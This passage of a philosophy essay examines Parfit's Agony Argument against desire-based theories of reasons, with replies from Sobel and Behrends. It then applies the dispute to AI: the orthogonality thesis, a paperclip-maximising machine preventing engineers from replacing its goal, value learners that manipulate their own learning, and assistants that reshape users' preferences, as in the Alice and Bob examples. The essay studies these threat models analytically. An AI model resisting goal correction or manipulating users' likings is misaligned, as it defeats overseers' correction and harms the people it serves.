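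Other philosophers cite people who want pointless things, such as John Rawls's man who wants to count blades of grass. Sobel finds the example odd, since nobody seems to object in the same way to stamp collecting or watching football. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that some things are not worth doing however much a person wants to do them. This would show only that desires lack authority where they conflict with an independent standard of what is worth doing, not that they lack it where there is no such standard, such as when choosing between listening to the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

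This is also an objection to the choice between "all" and "none". In a footnote, Sobel says that if people's favouring attitudes had to carry authority either always or never, cases like agony would support "never". But he thinks Parfit's argument rests on a confusion. For the full case, he refers readers to *A Robust Hybrid Theory of Well-Being* (2021), which he wrote with the philosopher Steven Wall. That paper is about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and in his 2019 paper Sobel takes no position on how well-being and reasons are related.

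Rejecting the choice between "all" and "none" hurts Parfit's argument more than it helps subjectivism. If desires give reasons about music but not about agony, Parfit is wrong that no desire gives a reason, but the subjectivist has to explain why the object of a desire affects whether it gives a reason. Behrends thinks no subjectivist can accept such a restriction without abandoning a central idea of the theory. Sobel has not adopted one as his own view. He writes that he makes these concessions for the sake of argument and is "less concessive elsewhere". To remain a subjectivist, he has to defend something close to "all", including what it implies about Case Two.

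### If every informed desire counts

Suppose the person in Case Two wants the future agony with a strength of 60 and will dislike it with a strength of 100 when it comes. If only present desires count, she has a reason of weight 60 to bring it about and none to avoid it. Under the Reasons Transfer Principle, her future dislike also gives her a reason of weight up to 100 to avoid it. If all that weight carries over, she ought not to bring the agony about.

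But subjectivism doesn't limit how strong her present desire can be. If its strength is 150, it outweighs the dislike. A strength of 60 is also enough if only half the later reason's weight carries over. In his third step, Parfit claims only that such a desire *could* give her a decisive reason, so one possible case is enough for his argument.

The restriction to now-for-now desires would help in some versions of the case. Her desire today for agony next week would then give her no reason, and if that desire is gone when the agony begins, only her dislike of it counts. But if she still wants the agony while she is in it, that desire also counts and may be stronger than the dislike.

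The transfer principle helps even less with a case that Behrends adapts from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A woman called Beatrice wants, for its own sake, to have a body too slim to keep her alive. Her preference survives ideal deliberation, and acting on it would frustrate none of her other desires. Behrends stresses that she is very unlike real people with anorexia. Agony necessarily involves disliking a sensation, but being slim does not, so there is no guaranteed future dislike to which the principle could apply. A subjectivist might appeal to the concerns Beatrice would have had if she had lived, but we can imagine that she would always have cared most about being slim.

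Sharon Street accepts that Beatrice would have most reason to starve herself. As Behrends quotes her, Street thinks this becomes plausible once we clearly imagine someone so consistent and free of illusion. She compares Beatrice to a climber who knowingly accepts a great risk of dying for a chance to summit K2. Behrends replies that we might give up trying to dissuade Beatrice without agreeing that she has most reason to starve herself. He adds that the climber only risks death, whereas Beatrice would certainly die, and that climbing K2 is an achievement. Street can largely dismiss the point about achievement, since she thinks value originates in people's attitudes. But the difference between risk and certainty weakens her comparison, and Behrends doubts that even the climber would have most reason to climb if the ascent were sure to kill him.

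Behrends also considers whether subjectivists could find another desire that counts against these plans. Schroeder has suggested that everyone shares some reasons because the same act would promote virtually any desire. But the person in Case Two has, by stipulation, no desire that avoiding agony would promote. David Velleman has suggested that every agent must have certain desires, such as a desire to understand herself. Behrends replies that Beatrice would make less sense to herself if she failed to act on what she values most, so this desire would support her plan.

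### Reasons from desires and from values

Behrends nevertheless thinks that Beatrice's desire gives her *some* reason. Suppose she must choose between dying in the way she prefers and dying in another way that is equally bad for her. Her preference then seems to determine which she has more reason to choose. So even a desire for something terrible can give some reason, and Parfit could not save his argument by claiming that it gives none.

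Behrends concludes that Parfit's third step is false because reasons have two sources. On his hybrid view, every telic desire that survives ideal deliberation can give a reason, but so can the value of things, regardless of what anyone wants. In Case Two, the person's desire gives her a reason to bring about the agony, but she has a stronger reason to avoid it, presumably because agony is bad. Behrends can therefore accept "all" without its absurd consequences, but he has to give up subjectivism.

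The hybrid view also has a difficulty, because it needs the badness of agony to outweigh a desire of any strength. If the badness gave a reason with a weight of 100, it would outweigh a desire with a weight of 60 but not one of 150. Behrends says we should reject any theory of weights that gives a different result, relying on the same intuitions about Case Two that he used against subjectivism. Rejecting those theories guarantees the right verdict but doesn't explain it. Behrends claims only that his view fits our intuitions better, and he allows that subjectivism may have compensating advantages.

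Sobel thinks that one of those advantages is unity. He doubts that objectivists can admit that desires give reasons in matters of taste without their theory looking "ad hoc and fundamentally disunified", although the philosopher Ruth Chang has made a preliminary case that they can. Sobel argues that tastes have authority because we know accurately what we are choosing, and he applies the same explanation to informed desires in general. But Beatrice is also fully informed, so if accurate information gives a desire its authority, her desire has authority too. Sobel's explanation of the ice cream case therefore makes it harder for him to avoid Street's conclusion.

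In his 2017 essay, Sobel acknowledges that people like Beatrice make it harder to extend subjectivism beyond matters of taste. He says that subjectivists must either show that their theory implies the intuitive verdict about such unusual people or explain why our intuitions about them are weaker evidence than they seem.

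## What the dispute implies for AI goals and for learning human values

Sobel wants subjectivism to explain the reasons of any agent, so it should also cover artificial agents, if they have reasons. Neither he nor Parfit applied it to AI in arguing about agony, so most of the links between their dispute and AI are inferences. The dispute bears on whether a highly intelligent machine would come to want what is worth wanting, and on which of a person's wants a machine should serve.

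### Intelligence and final goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Its usual statement comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill even to count the grains of sand on an island. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be much harder to build than others.

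Some moral realists, who think that things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them, reject the thesis. Their objection runs as follows.

1. There are reasons that do not depend on what anyone wants.
2. A highly intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. So a highly intelligent agent would not keep a final goal that these reasons condemn.

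*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases the objection on Parfit's example of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The post argues that a mind far cleverer than ours would surely see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and might see in the same way that paperclips are not worth pursuing. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

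Müller and Cannon (2021) made a related objection. They argued that a machine able to escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at achieving given goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that moral realism alone would not make such a machine safe. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and learning it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls the combination of these conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

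We can infer that the Agony Argument could support only the claim that some reasons do not depend on desires. Even that support is narrow, because Agatha's reason concerns her own agony. Sobel notes that Parfit would need a further argument, such as the old one that everyone has reason to be moral, to show that we have reasons that don't start from what anyone happens to favour. A machine that had reason to avoid its own suffering might still have no reason to care about human suffering.

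Parfit's argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that knowledge would move the agent, because he needs Agatha to be fully informed and still unmoved. Anyone who uses his argument against the orthogonality thesis must explain what a superintelligent machine would have that Agatha lacks. One answer is that she has not recognised that the facts give her a reason. But on Parfit's view a reason can exist without moving anyone, so his objectivism is compatible with the thesis.

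Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is irrational. The orthogonality thesis requires only that such a man could be intelligent, and someone could plan superbly for every day of the week without caring about Tuesdays. Bostrom adds that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be very good at achieving its goals and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. This defence works only if machines can, in practice, have the first ability without the second. If the training that made a machine a powerful planner also made it sensitive to moral reasons, defining intelligence narrowly would not separate the two abilities.

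Sobel's reply to Parfit removes one possible support for the realist objection, but it doesn't prove the thesis. A subjectivist could believe, as some Kantians do, that ideal deliberation would lead every agent to the same concerns, and so expect intelligent machines to become moral. Sobel finds such convergence unlikely, because immorality seems to him "mean and selfish" but not necessarily incoherent. The thesis therefore needs other arguments. For example, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

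A more recent objection does not depend on moral realism. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models learn human values along with human knowledge because the text they imitate contains both, so the two do not vary independently in these models. If so, that is good news about one way of building AI, and it would hold whether Parfit or Sobel was right about reasons. But it doesn't refute a thesis about which agents are possible.

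### A machine that wants only paperclips

Suppose a very capable machine wants nothing except paperclips. On a subjective theory, it has no reason to spare people unless they are useful for making paperclips. On an objective theory, it may have a decisive reason to spare them, but that reason might not motivate it. The theories differ on whether the machine is making a mistake if it harms people, but neither implies that it will spare them.

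If the Reasons Transfer Principle is a rule of rationality, a rational machine would heed its own later concerns. Suppose that each day a machine wants only that day's paperclips, and that it can either make ten today or build a press that will make a thousand tomorrow. If it acted only on its present desires, it would make the ten. The principle gives it a reason to build the press, which would make it more far-sighted and probably harder to stop. The principle would still give it no reason to heed our concerns, since they are not its own.

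The case becomes harder if the machine learns that engineers will replace its goal next month with preserving ecosystems. Bostrom argues that an agent generally has reason to prevent such changes, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. According to Häggström, the machine would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which would usually be keeping its goal. He imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens that, unless the first machine adopts the new goal, it will destroy that machine and every paperclip it finds. It also offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first machine complies. The first machine agrees only because this leads to more paperclips.

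The transfer principle seems to give the machine another kind of reason to accept the change, but both of the gaps that Sobel leaves open affect this inference. The machine will have reasons to protect ecosystems after the change, so the principle implies that it has some reason to start helping now. However, the machine's present goal opposes its later one, and the later one will never arise if the machine stops the engineers. It is also unclear whether the later concerns would be the machine's own. Sobel relies on people persisting through time, whereas Bostrom suggests that continuity of goals may be a key part of survival for software that can copy itself and swap memories. If a new goal makes a new agent, the principle does not apply.

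An unlimited version of the principle would not be reassuring either, because a well-behaved machine that expected hackers to give it a cruel goal would then have a reason to prepare to pursue that goal.

### Learning from what people want now

Designers can try value learning instead of trusting a machine to discover good goals. They would build a system that uses evidence to work out what people value, then acts on those values. Such a system may also resist changes to its goals. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning. He solves the problem for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but says this design may be too restrictive.

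Even a system that learns without interfering needs to know which of a person's attitudes to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the usual approach of inferring a person's preferences from her choices. In a common model, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is its expected utility to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1 and one option is better by one unit of expected utility, she picks it about 2.7 times as often as the other.

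The dispute suggests that an AI system that learned only from people's present choices would repeat the mistake Parfit accuses subjectivists of making. Suppose Agatha doesn't care about the pain she will feel next week, so she doesn't take the bitter medicine that would prevent it. The system would conclude that the pain counts for almost nothing and wouldn't give her the medicine. Sobel's principle would correct this by requiring the system to count how much she will dislike the pain when it comes.

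### Serving later likings

The same correction becomes risky when the system can change what a person will like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

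Alice's new liking passes Sobel's tests well. She likes something she is having now, and she knows exactly how it tastes. Once she has the liking, it gives her a reason to eat the food, so by the transfer principle she seems to have a reason beforehand to help bring that about. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends a similar view, that how good a life is for a person depends only on how she feels about it while leading it. On that view, Alice's earlier horror at a life she had not yet led would be no evidence that the life is bad for her.

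A person planning for herself can usually predict many of her later likings but must take them as they are, whereas the assistant can choose which ones Alice will have. If it may cite whatever Alice will later like, it can justify almost any influence on her by making sure she later likes the result. This is an inference from Sobel's principle, but Carroll and colleagues demonstrate the same incentive mathematically. They model a person's attitudes as a state that can change, with a different reward function for each state, and consider a system that maximises the sum of the rewards, each judged by the person's attitudes at that moment.

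In their numerical example, a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until the system exposes him to them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original attitudes, and each later one scores +100 by his new attitudes. Three exposures total +100, so the highest-scoring policy over any period longer than two steps is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Sobel might object that Bob's new attitudes rest on false beliefs, but he could not say that about Alice's enjoyment of the taste.

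Sobel has another reply in his 2017 essay, where he lists a theory that privileges a person's desires "when on heroin" among those that fail to capture her own point of view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, also uses heroin as an example in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He does not want a system to treat the craving he would have as an addict as a reason to give him heroin, and suggests that his *current* values should judge his future experiences, including the satisfaction of new desires. That would protect him from the drug, but it would not help Agatha, whose current values are indifferent to her future pain. A rule that blocks manufactured likings but still counts future agony has to distinguish between later attitudes, and the transfer principle doesn't do so.

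Carroll and colleagues show that fixing the target at a person's initial preferences can also lock her into them. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one, and will even change him back if he loses interest. They compare eight possible targets and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. One of their own proposals allows the system to act only if the result is better than inaction by the standards of every attitude the person might come to have, which in Bob's case leaves inaction as the only option.

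They also find that the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is acceptable, because the same model can describe a harmful change or a welcome one, depending on the story attached to it. Here the disagreement between Parfit and Sobel could affect an AI's design. Parfit would agree that Alice's new liking gives her a reason to eat fast food. But an objectivist can add that her health matters whatever she comes to like. A subjectivist has to base the objection on Alice's own concerns and explain why her earlier ones should prevail.

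### Serving informed preferences

Designers might instead aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a version of this called coherent extrapolated volition. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence with this target would do roughly what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree.

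The proposal resembles ideal-adviser theories, and Sobel is one of their best-known critics. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the attempt to define a person's good by her fully informed preferences "unworkable". Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) apply four of his objections to extrapolating a single person's wishes:

- Her informed self may give different advice at different times, and it would be ad hoc to pick one moment as authoritative.
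- She may need to live some lives in order to judge them, but living one could bias her judgement of the next. If she forgets each life before starting another and then recovers all the memories at once, remembering a life may be quite unlike living it.
- The process of forgetting and remembering might drive her insane.
- Having known something near perfection, her informed self might think that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

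They reply that Sobel was criticizing a definition of what is good for someone, which must be right in every case, whereas a machine needs only a good enough method of finding out. They suggest a simulated parliament of versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. This avoids the first three objections, though they admit that the fourth may remain and that the choice of members matters. By inference, it matters a great deal in Alice's case, because if the assistant can fill the seats with versions of her that it has already persuaded, the parliament will approve of the persuasion.

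Yudkowsky's comment offers an answer to the fourth objection. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, so an informed self might see ordinary life as a terrible loss. An adviser that judged outcomes directly, instead of comparing them with its own position, would not make this mistake.

More information may also fail to produce agreement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises extrapolated volition for implying that all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that our best selves would reject. The same problem arises for a system that serves one person. Beatrice, who wants to be too slim to live, is fully informed, so a system that served her informed preferences would apparently have to help her starve.

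Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of targeting preferences. Everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate those standards. Such an assistant could refuse to help Beatrice, or to wear down Alice's resolve, without settling whether all reasons come from desires. The people negotiating its standards would still have to decide when someone's informed wishes should prevail.
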